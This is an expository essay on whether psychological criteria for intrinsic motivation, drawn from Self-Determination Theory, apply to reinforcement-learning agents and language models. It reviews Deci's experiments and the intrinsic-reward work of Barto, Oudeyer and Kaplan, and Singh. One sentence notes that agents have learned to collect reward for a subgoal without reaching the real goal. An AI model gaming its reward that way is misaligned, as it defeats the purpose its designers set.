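# Whether psychological criteria for intrinsic motivation apply to artificial agents

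## What psychologists mean by intrinsic motivation and how they test for it

In psychology, intrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something for the satisfaction of doing it. Someone who does a crossword because she finds it absorbing is intrinsically motivated. If she does it for a cash prize, for praise or to avoid punishment, she is extrinsically motivated, because she wants a result separable from the activity. The best-known account of this distinction is Self-Determination Theory (SDT), which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from experiments Deci ran around 1970. Computer scientists later borrowed the term for programs that learn by trial and error, and turned parts of the psychology into formulas. The psychologists' criteria are more specific than "doing it for fun", and whether they still mean anything when applied to a program depends on their details.

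### The definition

Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction rather than for a separable consequence. The overview *Intrinsic Motivation*, on the theory's website, describes that satisfaction as a feeling of interest or enjoyment that is inseparable from the activity. The definition therefore concerns the reason for an action, which cannot be determined from the action alone. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) point out in *Beyond Reinforcement* that one person can read a book because the content is interesting and another can read it for a reward.

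Doing something for its own sake is different from doing it without outside pressure. A man who jogs every morning because he would feel ashamed if he didn't has an internal motivation, since nobody is pushing him. But it is still extrinsic, because relief from shame is a consequence separable from the running. A student who willingly memorises dull anatomy tables because she wants to be a surgeon is also extrinsically motivated. Ryan and Deci distinguish her sharply from a student who feels forced, but both study for the sake of something else.

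Intrinsic motivation is different from pleasantness. Pride on finishing a tax return is pleasant, but it comes after the work and depends on the outcome, so SDT counts it as an extrinsic consequence. People and other animals also do painful things for their own sake. Ryan and colleagues mention early experiments in which animals put up with pain, or went without food and water, for a chance to explore.

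Most everyday activities involve several of these motives at once, so psychologists usually ask how much intrinsic motivation is present and how it changes. Their definition of it has also changed somewhat. In the paper that started the field, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Deci called people intrinsically motivated when they receive "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". This definition doesn't mention feelings, so a program could meet it fairly easily. The later definition, which includes interest and enjoyment, is much harder to meet.

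### Deci's puzzle experiment

When Deci began his research, most experimental psychologists explained behaviour by reinforcement, the idea that an action becomes more frequent when good consequences follow it. But they knew of cases that were hard to explain this way. Harry Harlow had seen primates explore without a reward, and their exploration suffered once he introduced rewards. Ryan and Deci, in *Brick by Brick*, credit him with coining the term "intrinsic motivation" in 1950. Robert White proposed in 1959 that animals and people need to affect their surroundings, and he called this need effectance motivation. Richard de Charms added in 1968 that people want to feel like the "origin" of their actions and not like a "pawn", and he guessed that a reward could make someone who felt like an origin feel like a pawn.

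Deci asked what happens when someone is paid for an activity she already enjoys and the pay then stops. The standard theories implied that she would do the activity more while she was paid and then gradually return to her earlier level. Deci predicted that she would end up doing it less than she had before the payment.

He tested the prediction on 24 people in two groups. Each person came for three sessions, at least a day apart, and worked on Soma puzzles, which involve fitting three-dimensional pieces together to match a drawing. In the middle of each session, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The participant could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else, and a hidden observer timed how many seconds they spent on the puzzles.

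The first session was the same for everybody. In the second, Deci offered one group a dollar for each puzzle solved and did not mention money to the other. In the third he told the paid group that the budget had run out, so that nobody expected anything. If *T*₁ and *T*₃ are the seconds of free puzzle-solving in the first and third sessions, the quantity of interest is

(*T*₃ − *T*₁) for the paid group, minus (*T*₃ − *T*₁) for the unpaid group.

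A negative value means that payment left people less inclined to do puzzles than they would have been without it. The subtraction matters because people may tire of puzzles even without payment, so a fall in the paid group alone would be weak evidence that payment was the cause.

The paid group spent much less time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, and the unpaid group had no comparable drop. With so few participants, though, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

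Psychologists still use this procedure, which they call the free-choice test. They measure how long a person keeps up an activity when she is alone, believes that nobody is watching, has other things to do and expects no reward for continuing. These conditions help rule out other reasons for continuing. Being alone makes it less likely that she is trying to please the experimenter, and having magazines to read makes it less likely that she does puzzles only out of boredom. The conditions are never perfect. Ryan and colleagues note that people may still feel they ought to perform during a break in the middle of an experiment.

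Deci published two companion experiments in the same paper. At a college newspaper, he paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped, while a second team got nothing. The unpaid team kept getting faster, but the formerly paid team hardly improved. Speed is a poor measure of interest, since people can also work fast to finish a task they dislike. The other experiment repeated the puzzle design with praise instead of money. The praised group's free-choice activity stayed steady, while the control group's declined.

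In *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, Calder (1975) listed a number of problems with the experiments. Ryan and colleagues, who work within SDT, concede most of the possible criticisms: tiny samples, groups that differed before anyone was paid, and results that held for men but not for women. They think no leading journal would accept the 1971 paper today. Deci simplified the design within a year by randomly assigning people to a reward condition, running a single session, and comparing the groups on one free-choice period at the end.

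### The undermining effect and the quarrel about its size

The undermining effect is a fall in free-choice activity after a reward for that activity is withdrawn. Nobody in this literature denies that rewards motivate people while they are still receiving them.

Other psychologists soon found the effect elsewhere. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some schoolchildren a "good player award" for drawing, and days later those children drew less in their free time than children who had received no award. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found something similar in toddlers of about 20 months, who at first helped a clumsy adult nearly 90 percent of the time. Toddlers who were given a toy for helping later helped less than those who received praise or no response. In 2010 Kou Murayama and colleagues had adults play a stopwatch game in a brain scanner. Players who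 had been promised money for success played less in their free time afterwards than players whose payment had come as a surprise. Their brains' reward areas also responded less to the game once the money was no longer offered.

Deci's explanation, which he and Ryan formalised as cognitive evaluation theory, is that a reward has a controlling aspect and an informational one. Intrinsic motivation falls when people come to see the reward as the cause of what they do, and rises when they take it as evidence that they are good at something. The net effect depends on how the person interprets the reward. The theory therefore predicts that promising people money for each puzzle they solve will lower their intrinsic motivation, paying them just for turning up will lower it little or not at all, and praising them sincerely will raise it.

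Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan checked those predictions against 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. For free-choice activity they found:

- *d* = −0.40 for rewards that depended on engaging in the task;
- *d* = −0.36 for rewards that depended on completing it, as Deci's dollar had;
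- *d* = −0.28 for rewards that depended on doing it well.

If the times follow a bell curve, an effect size of −0.40 puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. This is a real but modest shift, and many rewarded people would still spend longer on the activity than many unrewarded people. Positive feedback, by contrast, increased free-choice activity.

These figures came out of a dispute over whether rewards undermine intrinsic motivation. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the same literature and concluded that the harm from rewards was limited and easy to prevent, and in 1996 Robert Eisenberger and Cameron called the undermining effect a myth. Deci's side replied that the earlier analysis contained wrong numbers and misclassified studies, and Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) described it as seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic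 Motivation in Education*. Cameron's side responded with *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. Ryan and colleagues therefore understate the opposition when they write that the 1999 reanalysis met no significant challenge.

The two sides disagreed partly about which experiments to pool. Deci's side objected to mixing dull tasks with interesting ones, because a reward can hardly undermine interest in a task that bored people from the start. On interesting tasks, the two sides agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. Cameron's group accepted that a tangible reward, promised beforehand and only loosely tied to the quality of the work, can reduce later free-choice activity, but they rejected the claim that rewards do this in general. The safer claim to apply to another kind of subject is the narrow one, that some rewards reduce later free-choice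 activity on tasks that were interesting to begin with, compared with a group that got no reward.

### Asking people

The other standard measure is self-report. After a task, SDT researchers give people the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a questionnaire in which they rate statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). Researchers treat its interest and enjoyment scale as the measure of intrinsic motivation itself. That scale includes items such as "I enjoyed doing this activity very much" and "I thought this was a boring activity", which is scored in reverse. Other scales cover things that SDT connects with intrinsic motivation, including perceived competence, perceived choice, effort, and pressure or tension. A high effort score doesn't by itself indicate intrinsic motivation, because people can try hard at things they dislike.

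Questionnaires and free-choice measures sometimes give different results. In the 1999 meta-analysis, rewards for engaging in a task lowered reported interest by 0.15 standard deviations and rewards for completing it by 0.17, less than half of their effect on behaviour. Rewards for doing well had no significant effect on reported interest. The gap could mean that people report their interest poorly, or that free-choice time reflects something besides interest.

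Direct evidence supports the second reading. SDT researchers have led some participants to treat a task as a test of their own worth and then withheld positive feedback on their performance. In the free-choice period, these people kept going longer than participants who were absorbed in the task, presumably to prove something to themselves, but they did not report the interest or sense of choice that normally goes with intrinsic motivation. Judged only by how long they persisted, they would have seemed the most intrinsically motivated. This is the best reason for using both measures together, since people may persist for the sake of their self-esteem without reporting interest, or report interest out of politeness and then stop.

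Toddlers and monkeys can't answer questionnaires, so researchers have to rely on other evidence. Psychologists still attribute intrinsic motivation to both, and Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, extend the idea to other mammals. They also allow that motives can be unconscious, and that researchers can study them through behaviour or physiology as well as through reports.

### Three needs and a scale of regulation

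SDT explains intrinsic motivation by three psychological needs. Competence is the need to feel effective in what one does, and it has several facets that matter when someone tries to express it as an equation. Autonomy is the need to experience one's actions as willed and endorsed by oneself. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to others, to care for them and be cared for. Ryan and Deci treat these needs roughly as biologists treat nutrients, in that people explore, learn and do well when their surroundings meet the needs and suffer when their surroundings frustrate them. A need in this sense differs from a goal because people rarely set out to satisfy it, though they notice when it goes unmet.

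The needs for competence and autonomy matter for intrinsic motivation generally, but the need for relatedness matters only for some of it, since people happily do puzzles alone. In *Brick by Brick*, Ryan and Deci insist that competence is not enough without autonomy. Someone can be very good at a job, and know it, but still feel that other people control what they do there.

The word "autonomy" causes confusion here because engineering and SDT use it differently. In engineering, an autonomous system works without supervision. In SDT, autonomy means volition, a willingness without inner conflict. A person can therefore follow instructions autonomously if she agrees with them, and can act without autonomy even when she is alone. Because pressure can also come from inside, *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) applies the distinction between supporting autonomy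 and controlling behaviour to events within a person as well as to outside influences such as bosses and deadlines.

SDT therefore divides extrinsic motivation into types, ordered by how far the person has made the reason for acting her own. For example, a student who does not enjoy her statistics homework may still do it for reasons that are more or less her own.

- External regulation: she does it because her parents will stop her allowance otherwise.
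- Introjected regulation: she does it because she would feel guilty or stupid if she didn't. The parents have gone and the pressure has moved inside.
- Identified regulation: she does it because she wants to become an epidemiologist and accepts that epidemiologists need statistics.
- Integrated regulation: she has squared that aim with the rest of what she values, and care with evidence has become part of who she is.

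In SDT, external and introjected regulation count as controlled, and identified and integrated regulation count as autonomous. Intrinsic motivation lies beyond integrated regulation, at the autonomous end of the scale, and amotivation, the absence of intention to act, lies at the other end. Even a student whose regulation is integrated does her homework for the sake of something else. An agent could therefore fully adopt an aim as its own and pursue it for decades without being intrinsically motivated.

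### The criteria

Out of all this come five criteria that one might try on an artificial agent:

- No separable result. The agent does the activity for what is in it and not for something the activity brings.
- Persistence in free choice. The agent keeps the activity up when no reward is on offer and it could do something else.
- Need satisfaction. The activity gives the agent a sense of competence and autonomy, and in some cases relatedness.
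- Self-endorsement. The agent acts from reasons that it accepts as its own.
- Reported interest. The agent, when asked, describes the activity as interesting or enjoyable.

Only the first criterion is part of the definition of intrinsic motivation, and it is also the only one that nobody can observe directly. Persistence and reported interest are evidence for it, but each can mislead. According to SDT, need satisfaction sustains intrinsic motivation, so finding it is evidence of intrinsic motivation but not proof. Self-endorsement is necessary but not sufficient, because the future epidemiologist has it too without being intrinsically motivated. A subject that meets one criterion may well fail another, and psychologists find such cases interesting rather than paradoxical.

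### Some vocabulary for machines

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that borrowed most from this psychology, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and picks actions, over and over. The rule by which it picks them is its policy, usually a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. After an action, the training set-up computes a further number, the reward. Training changes the weights so as to raise the expected total

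*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the successive rewards and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a quantity the training procedure uses to alter the agent, and the agent need not observe it or represent it in any way. Deci meant something different by a reward, since his participants knew about the dollar and could want or resent it. A designer can attach reward to winning a game, which looks like pay for results, or to finding something unexpected, which looks more like curiosity, but the training procedure uses both rewards in the same way.

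Developers normally fix an agent's weights once training ends. The agent still observes and acts, but its experience no longer changes its policy, and often nobody computes a reward. This has no close counterpart in people, who keep learning during the free-choice period, and the difference complicates running Deci's test on a machine.

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They adjust the network's weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on feedback. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning uses that prediction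 as the reward. For mathematics or programming, the reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. When someone uses the model later, the conversation so far affects what it writes next, but the weights usually don't change.

The text from the first stage includes many people's descriptions of what they enjoy and what bores them, and the feedback in the second stage can favour some ways of talking about oneself over others. A language model can therefore fill in the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, which a monkey cannot, but it has learned to produce such answers in a way that the inventory's designers had no reason to consider.

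## Intrinsic reward and internal reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can look like a theory of extrinsic motivation only, because an agent learns to do whatever earns the most reward, and a designer has usually tied that reward to a task. Researchers who wanted agents to explore and play as children do therefore had to decide what makes a reward intrinsic. Most people who work on the question have given up the idea that an intrinsic reward is one that comes from inside the agent, which is a poor definition, but the words "intrinsic" and "internal" still get mixed up.

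### The critic inside the organism

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and its environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which returns its current state and a reward. The critic is the part of the environment that computes the reward. In backgammon, the critic might return 1 when the program wins and 0 when it loses.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, redrew the diagram of agent and environment. The field's standard textbook had warned that the box marked "agent" corresponds only to the component that learns from reward, not to a whole animal or robot. They therefore divided the environment into an external part, the world around the organism, and an internal part, everything inside the organism except the learning component. They put the critic, which produces the reward signal, in the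 internal part because an animal's critic is in its head, where brain processes monitor both the outside world and the body.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, follows neuroscientists in using "reward" for an object or event, such as food or a word of praise, and "reward signal" for the number that reaches the learning component. The dollar in Deci's experiment was therefore a reward. Praise becomes a reward signal only after passing through the agent's internal environment, and the same piece of food produces a different signal in a hungry animal than in a full one. The distinction doesn't change the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which *r* is the reward signal.

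In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2005), Barto and Şimşek concluded that if every reward signal originates inside the organism, then "all reward is intrinsic". Taken literally, this would abolish Deci's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, because even someone who hates her job and does it for the salary gets her reward signals from her own brain.

Barto and Şimşek also redefined extrinsic and intrinsic reward by the purpose of the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward signal to each situation or action. Reward is extrinsic if the function is specific to one problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching lifts. It is intrinsic if the function is designed to help with learning across a wide class of problems, for example by encouraging the agent to explore or to improve its predictions. The underlying idea, that an organism's motivational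 system shouldn't need redesigning for each new problem, already appears in the 2004 paper.

This works well enough for engineering, but it is an odd definition of motivation because the classification depends on the range of problems the designer had in mind. A reward for opening doors would be extrinsic in a robot that has one door to open and intrinsic in a robot that must find its way around many buildings, even if both robots run the same code.

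Barto and Şimşek also noticed that the two kinds of reward can interfere with each other. Adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, so the agent may explore at the expense of its task. One remedy is to let the intrinsic reward fade. The interference is roughly the reverse of the undermining effect, in which a payment reduces later interest. Its mechanism is also simpler, since the two rewards compete within one total.

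Barto's group treats intrinsic rewards as primary rather than secondary. Psychologists call a reward primary if evolution built it in, as with food, and secondary if the animal has learned that it predicts a primary reward, as when a cat comes running at the sound of a tin. If curiosity were secondary, animals would explore because exploring had led to food before. Barto reviews the evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. A secondary reward also loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without any other reward.

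### Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan complained that their colleagues used "intrinsic" to mean "internal" and "extrinsic" to mean "external". They argued, in line with SDT, that a child who does her homework to get a certain job when she grows up has an internal motivation that is still extrinsic. Their other example is a child who loves tennis and has to cycle to the court, but doesn't care for cycling. Her motivation for the ride is internal and extrinsic, even though she plays tennis for its own sake.

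Barto's group agrees that location can't settle whether a reward is intrinsic, so the slogan about all reward being intrinsic makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most reward signals combine information from inside and outside the animal. The signal from food depends on the food and on how hungry the animal is, and the signal from curiosity depends on an event in the world and on how well the animal could predict it. The two groups disagree about which criterion should replace location.

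Oudeyer and Kaplan wanted a criterion that someone could program. They thought the psychologists' criterion, whether the agent acts for a separable result, might be circular. Playing tennis can produce both enjoyment and a trophy, and to call the enjoyment part of the activity but the trophy separate from it, one must already know which results count as separable.

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity in the 1950s and 1960s, held that exploration depends above all on properties such as novelty, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity. He called these properties collative because they all involve collating, or comparing, information. Something is novel only in comparison with what a person has met before, and a surprise is a mismatch between what the person expected and what they perceived. Berlyne contrasted these properties with hunger, thirst and pain, which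 he counted as sources of extrinsic motivation.

Oudeyer and Kaplan turned this into a definition. An activity is intrinsically motivating for an autonomous entity if its interest depends primarily on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics". The stimuli may be present or remembered, or may arrive at the same time through different sensors. The quoted phrase is the main restriction. A robot receives a stream of numbers from its sensors, and an intrinsic reward may use only the patterns in those numbers, such as whether they are unusual or how far they differ from a prediction, and not the fact that one of them is the temperature. The definition first appeared in 2008, in a reworking of Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, which had set out a typology of computational approaches. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic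 Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2023, still uses it.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition fits curiosity better than it fits intrinsic motivation in general. They accept that a reward for familiar, predictable situations would be intrinsic by their definition, although it wouldn't normally make a robot explore. A robot with that reward might do best by facing a blank wall. The definition also leaves out some things that people do for their own sake, because it excludes any measure that presupposes the meaning of a sensor channel, and colour is one of their examples. So a toddler who stares at a red lamp because she loves red would not be intrinsically motivated by this definition, even though she enjoys it and wants nothing further from it. Under SDT, her behaviour would count as intrinsically motivated.

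### Three robots

Suppose a robot gets a reward signal whenever its battery level rises, and learns to seek its charger. Designers have built many agents this way, with low power or fuel standing in for hunger. The critic is inside the robot, so the reward is internal. Oudeyer and Kaplan would not call it intrinsic, because the reward function must specify which number is the battery level. A psychologist would probably agree, since the robot goes to the charger for the electricity. The case is less clear under Barto and Şimşek's definition. A full battery is useful for every job the robot will ever have, so the reward seems problem-independent, but it teaches the robot only how to recharge.

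Suppose a person watches a second robot and awards it points for tidying a room. This is the closest case to Deci's paid puzzle-solvers. Barto and colleagues mention such rewards, which come from other agents who can observe only the learner's outward behaviour. On the redrawn diagram, the points still have to pass through the robot's internal environment, so even this reward would be intrinsic according to the slogan, which is the best reason not to rely on it. The reward is extrinsic under every other definition, since the points are specific to one task, they matter because of what that channel means, and they are separable from tidying.

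The person could also give points for anything she finds surprising. The robot would then produce novel behaviour, and an observer might well call it curious. But she would be comparing the robot's behaviour with her own expectations, and the robot would still be collecting points.

A third robot computes its own reward from surprise, so the reward is higher when it predicts its next sensor readings badly. Oudeyer and Kaplan count this as intrinsic, as do Barto and Şimşek, and they would even if the surprise came from somebody awarding points at random. Surprise seems to be part of exploring in a way that electricity isn't part of driving across a room, so the robot appears to meet the first psychological criterion, that the agent acts for no separable result. But a psychologist has more reason to hesitate over the later SDT definition, which also requires interest or enjoyment, because a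 prediction error is only the distance between two lists of numbers and may not amount to either.

The robot with the charger and the robot with the surprise reward have their critics in the same place, and both critics depend on something in the outside world, either a charger or a surprising event. The source of the reward therefore doesn't distinguish the two robots.

### Searching for the best reward function

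Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) published a later paper with the same main title as the 2004 one, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They asked which reward functions evolution would favour, instead of defining an intrinsic reward and building it in, and then looked at whether the favoured functions contained anything that resembled play or curiosity.

Their framework has five ingredients:

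- an agent *A*, meaning a particular learning program;
- a set *R* of reward functions that the agent could use;
- a probability distribution *P* over environments in which the agent might find itself;
- a history *h*, which records everything that the agent observes and does in one lifetime;
- a fitness function *F*, which gives each history a score, such as the number of offspring or the amount of food eaten.

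The agent never learns from *F*. It learns from a reward function *r*, and *F* serves only to judge how its life went. The optimal reward function is then

*r*ₒₚₜ = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], over all *r* in *R*,

where E stands for the average over environments drawn from *P* and over the histories that the agent produces in them while learning from *r*. In practice, one takes a candidate reward function, lets the agent live with it in many environments, averages the fitness scores, and repeats this for the next candidate. The candidate with the highest average wins.

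The set *R* also includes the fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent for fitness as it accumulates. By definition, the optimal function can't do worse than this one. It may do better, in which case evolution would favour animals that find something rewarding besides survival and reproduction.

The first experiment put the agent in a 6 × 6 grid with barriers dividing it into four rooms. Two corners held boxes, and which two varied between environments. A closed box contained food. Once opened, a box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent counted as hungry except for one step after eating, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which set a value for every combination of hunger and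 box positions.

In one condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The best reward function rewarded the agent for eating, but it also gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for having a half-open box in front of it, while other hungry states received slightly less than zero. In effect, it rewarded opening boxes. In the other condition, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, when nothing the agent did could raise its fitness. The best reward function still gave a half-open box a higher reward than the alternatives, −0.01 against −0.05, so the agent spent the first half finding and opening boxes and had already learned how to do this when food arrived.

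In both conditions, the best reward function outperformed the best fitness-based one over a lifetime. With the best reward function, the agent ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while with the fitness-based one it mostly stayed beside a single box and waited for it to close. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents did worse because they played too much and didn't stop to eat.

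The researchers designed the experiment to allow this result. They let the reward functions depend on the state of the boxes so that a function could encourage playing with them, and they chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. The experiment shows that selection for fitness can produce a reward for something that has no immediate use, but it is weak evidence about how often that would happen in an environment nobody had designed.

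Their second experiment had more striking results. The agent lived in a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. It could detect the worm only from the same square. After the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent planned its moves with a model of the world built from experience, but the model took account only of what the agent could currently observe. It therefore predicted worms where the agent had found them before, and couldn't record which corridors the agent had just checked.

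The reward functions in this experiment combined two quantities. One was 1 if the agent had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other was

1 − 1/*c*,

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action that the agent took one step ago scores 0, an action from ten steps ago scores 0.9, and one from the distant past scores almost 1. It is a small bonus for doing something that one hasn't done lately.

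The best combination gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989. Over a life of 10,000 steps, an agent with that reward ate about 409 worms on average, while an agent that moved at random ate about 61. The agent rewarded only for eating, which was all that mattered for fitness, averaged about one because it got stuck waiting for food that its model wrongly predicted.

The bonus helped because the agent's model was bad, so the result doesn't prove that curiosity is generally better than greed. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor memory. With unlimited time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method, an agent in the box experiment could have learned the best behaviour from a simple reward for eating. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who made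 a similar argument about people. If we fully understood how the world works, wanting only to maximise our descendants would be best in evolutionary terms. Because we don't, we do better if we also want food and sex.

### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues concluded from these experiments that no feature strictly separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Evolution makes things rewarding when they tend to lead to reproductive success. Eating does so quite directly, while play does so through a long and uncertain chain of causes, and we call play intrinsically motivated because we can't easily see its eventual reproductive benefit. Even sex, they note, only predicts evolutionary success. Barto compares the most and least direct cases to applied and basic research. Basic research has enormous practical value in the long run, though it might be hard to tell from applied research by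 observing a laboratory briefly.

Barto also uses this view to explain why Berlyne's variables are so prominent. A reward can evolve only if it depends on features that stay much the same from one generation to the next. The location of food changes, but animals of the same species have similar internal mechanisms, including memory and expectation. A reward for novelty or surprise depends on those mechanisms, so it stays useful in many environments.

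The two approaches are only partly reconciled, because they don't classify every experiment the same way. The bonus in the worm experiment is intrinsic under both, since it compares the present with the past and doesn't depend on what the action is. The reward for opening boxes is intrinsic for Singh and colleagues, who present it as a reward for play, but it fails Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition because the reward function has to encode that a certain number means "half-open box".

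The continuum has a larger problem as an account of what the psychologists meant. It ranks activities by their distance from reproductive success, whereas the psychologists asked why a person acts. Paying into a pension is far from reproductive success, yet hardly anyone does it for its own sake. Singh and colleagues could answer that their continuum covers only primary rewards, and that people save because they have learned what savings bring.

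That answer seems right, but it brings back a fairly sharp distinction between actions that trigger a reward signal themselves and actions that matter to the agent only because of what it has learned will follow. In the grid world, opening a box earned a reward, like the tennis, while walking across the room earned nothing, like the bicycle ride. This distinction is probably the closest that reinforcement learning comes to the psychologists' "separable consequence". But it doesn't single out curiosity, because eating also triggers the signal directly.

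Barto doesn't want to discard the psychologists' distinction between acting for a specific rewarding outcome and acting because something is inherently interesting or enjoyable. He thinks it is adequate for most purposes, even if nobody can formalise it completely.

### Can a reward that a designer wrote be intrinsic?

Many people feel that all of this misses something simple. Somebody typed the reward function into a computer, so the agent is working for that person, whatever the function contains. Barto and Şimşek raise a short version of this objection before rejecting it: a reinforcement learning system seems clearly extrinsically motivated because it works for rewards that someone else supplies. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

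1. A trained agent acts as it does because training pushed it towards whatever earned the most reward.
2. A designer chose the reward function, for the designer's own purposes.
3. An agent that acts because of a reward chosen by someone else is acting for a result separable from the activity.
4. Therefore everything a trained agent does is extrinsically motivated, including its exploration.

The first two premises are true of ordinary reinforcement learning, although the first does not imply that the agent aims at the reward. The third premise is the weak one because it infers what a motive is for from where it came from. Parents may give their daughter a chess set hoping it will improve her mathematics. If she comes to love chess, their purpose doesn't turn her love of it into a wish for better marks.

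The reply from evolution is that the same point applies to every animal. Monkeys find puzzles rewarding because of natural selection, not by choice, since monkeys that handled things left more descendants. If an outside origin were enough to make a motive extrinsic, Harlow's monkeys would have been extrinsically motivated, and so would everyone who does crosswords. Psychologists introduced the term "intrinsic motivation" for cases like these, so it is more reasonable to give up the third premise. As Singh and colleagues point out, psychologists never doubted that exploration helps animals survive. They asked whether an animal explores because it has learned during its own life that exploring leads to food or safety.

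Evolution and a designer are analogous in the ways this reply needs. Both determine, before the individual starts to learn, what it will find rewarding. The individual doesn't need access to the measure of success that either process uses. The agent in the grid world has no access to its fitness score, and a monkey working on a puzzle isn't keeping track of how many descendants it has. The search over reward functions can represent either natural selection or an engineer trying out designs.

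In other respects the analogy between a designer and evolution is poor. Evolution has no purposes and can't supervise anybody, whereas a designer can watch a particular agent, dislike what she sees and change its reward. This makes her more like an employer than like natural selection. The robot that gets points for tidying is always under this kind of control. The objection still partly applies to it, because the person uses the points to get a result she wants and can stop giving them.

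Evolution also selects reward functions over huge numbers of lives in varied surroundings, whereas designers often write one by hand for a single task. The standard textbook advises designers to use reward to specify what an agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for anyone relying on intuition, because many agents have learned to collect the reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the real goal. They found their own exceptions to this advice through an extensive search.

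An animal's critic keeps running for as long as the animal lives, and Singh and colleagues stress that what psychologists call intrinsic rewards are as long-lived as the reward of food. A developer can switch off a language model's critic when training ends, so the redrawn diagram doesn't describe a model in use very well.

The reply removes one reason for denying that an artificial agent could be intrinsically motivated, but it gives no reason to think that any agent is. Singh and colleagues write that evolution gave exploration and play a positive hedonic valence, which they gloss as making them rewarding. What is rewarding to an animal may well also feel good to it, but in a program "rewarding" means only that a number goes up, and Barto acknowledges that the standard theory of reinforcement learning does not mention feelings of pleasantness. The origin of a reward also does not settle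 whether an agent endorses its reasons for acting, which is a separate criterion in SDT.

### Internal reward as a sign of general intelligence

A contributor to an online AI forum once proposed that internally rewarded behaviour might be an early sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. The contributor reasoned that people value rewards they generate themselves at least as much as external ones, while AI researchers train agents on rewards that someone provides, so an AI that began to prefer internal rewards would be more like a person. Another contributor replied that several existing designs already include intrinsic motivation, and that an agent of any size or ability could have it.

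The reply is correct, and the worm experiment illustrates it clearly. The agent's environment had only nine squares, and the agent couldn't remember which corridor it had just left, yet its intrinsic reward accounted for most of its success. If the proposal requires only that the reward be internal, the robot with the charger also qualifies.

The original proposal may have referred more narrowly to behaviour that appears without anyone having planned it. But nobody set the weight on the novelty bonus by hand either. An automated search found it, for an agent that could only move in four directions and eat.

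## Competence: the psychological need that has been put into formulas

Some researchers have started from SDT and looked for formulas that fit it, whereas nobody meant the novelty bonus in the worm experiment to model a psychological need. These researchers have made the most progress on competence, the need to feel effective in what one does, because computer scientists had already spent years writing rewards for getting better at things. Their work also exposed a problem in SDT, which uses "competence" for several different things, and a formula for one can contradict a formula for another.

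### What SDT means by competence

Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, distinguish four facets of competence, which they drew from SDT texts published between 1985 and 2023:

- Effectance: a person observes that her action has consequences, whether or not she intended them.
- Skill use: she observes an opportunity to use a skill, or observes that she is using one.
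- Task performance: she observes that she is doing well at something she set out to do, possibly at a level that takes skill.
- Capacity growth: she observes that her skills are getting stronger, or that she has more of them.

Someone learning the piano may experience all four in an afternoon, but the four can also occur separately. In *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) give examples from video games. Players enjoy lavish sights and sounds in response to their button presses even when they are playing badly, which is effectance without task performance. Players of very difficult games report that they are learning while their characters die repeatedly, which is growth without good performance. People who are certain to win an easy game report feeling competent, though they may learn nothing from it.

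The list of four facets is not settled. The same researchers wrote both papers, but the 2026 paper leaves out skill use and refers to "at least three" facets.

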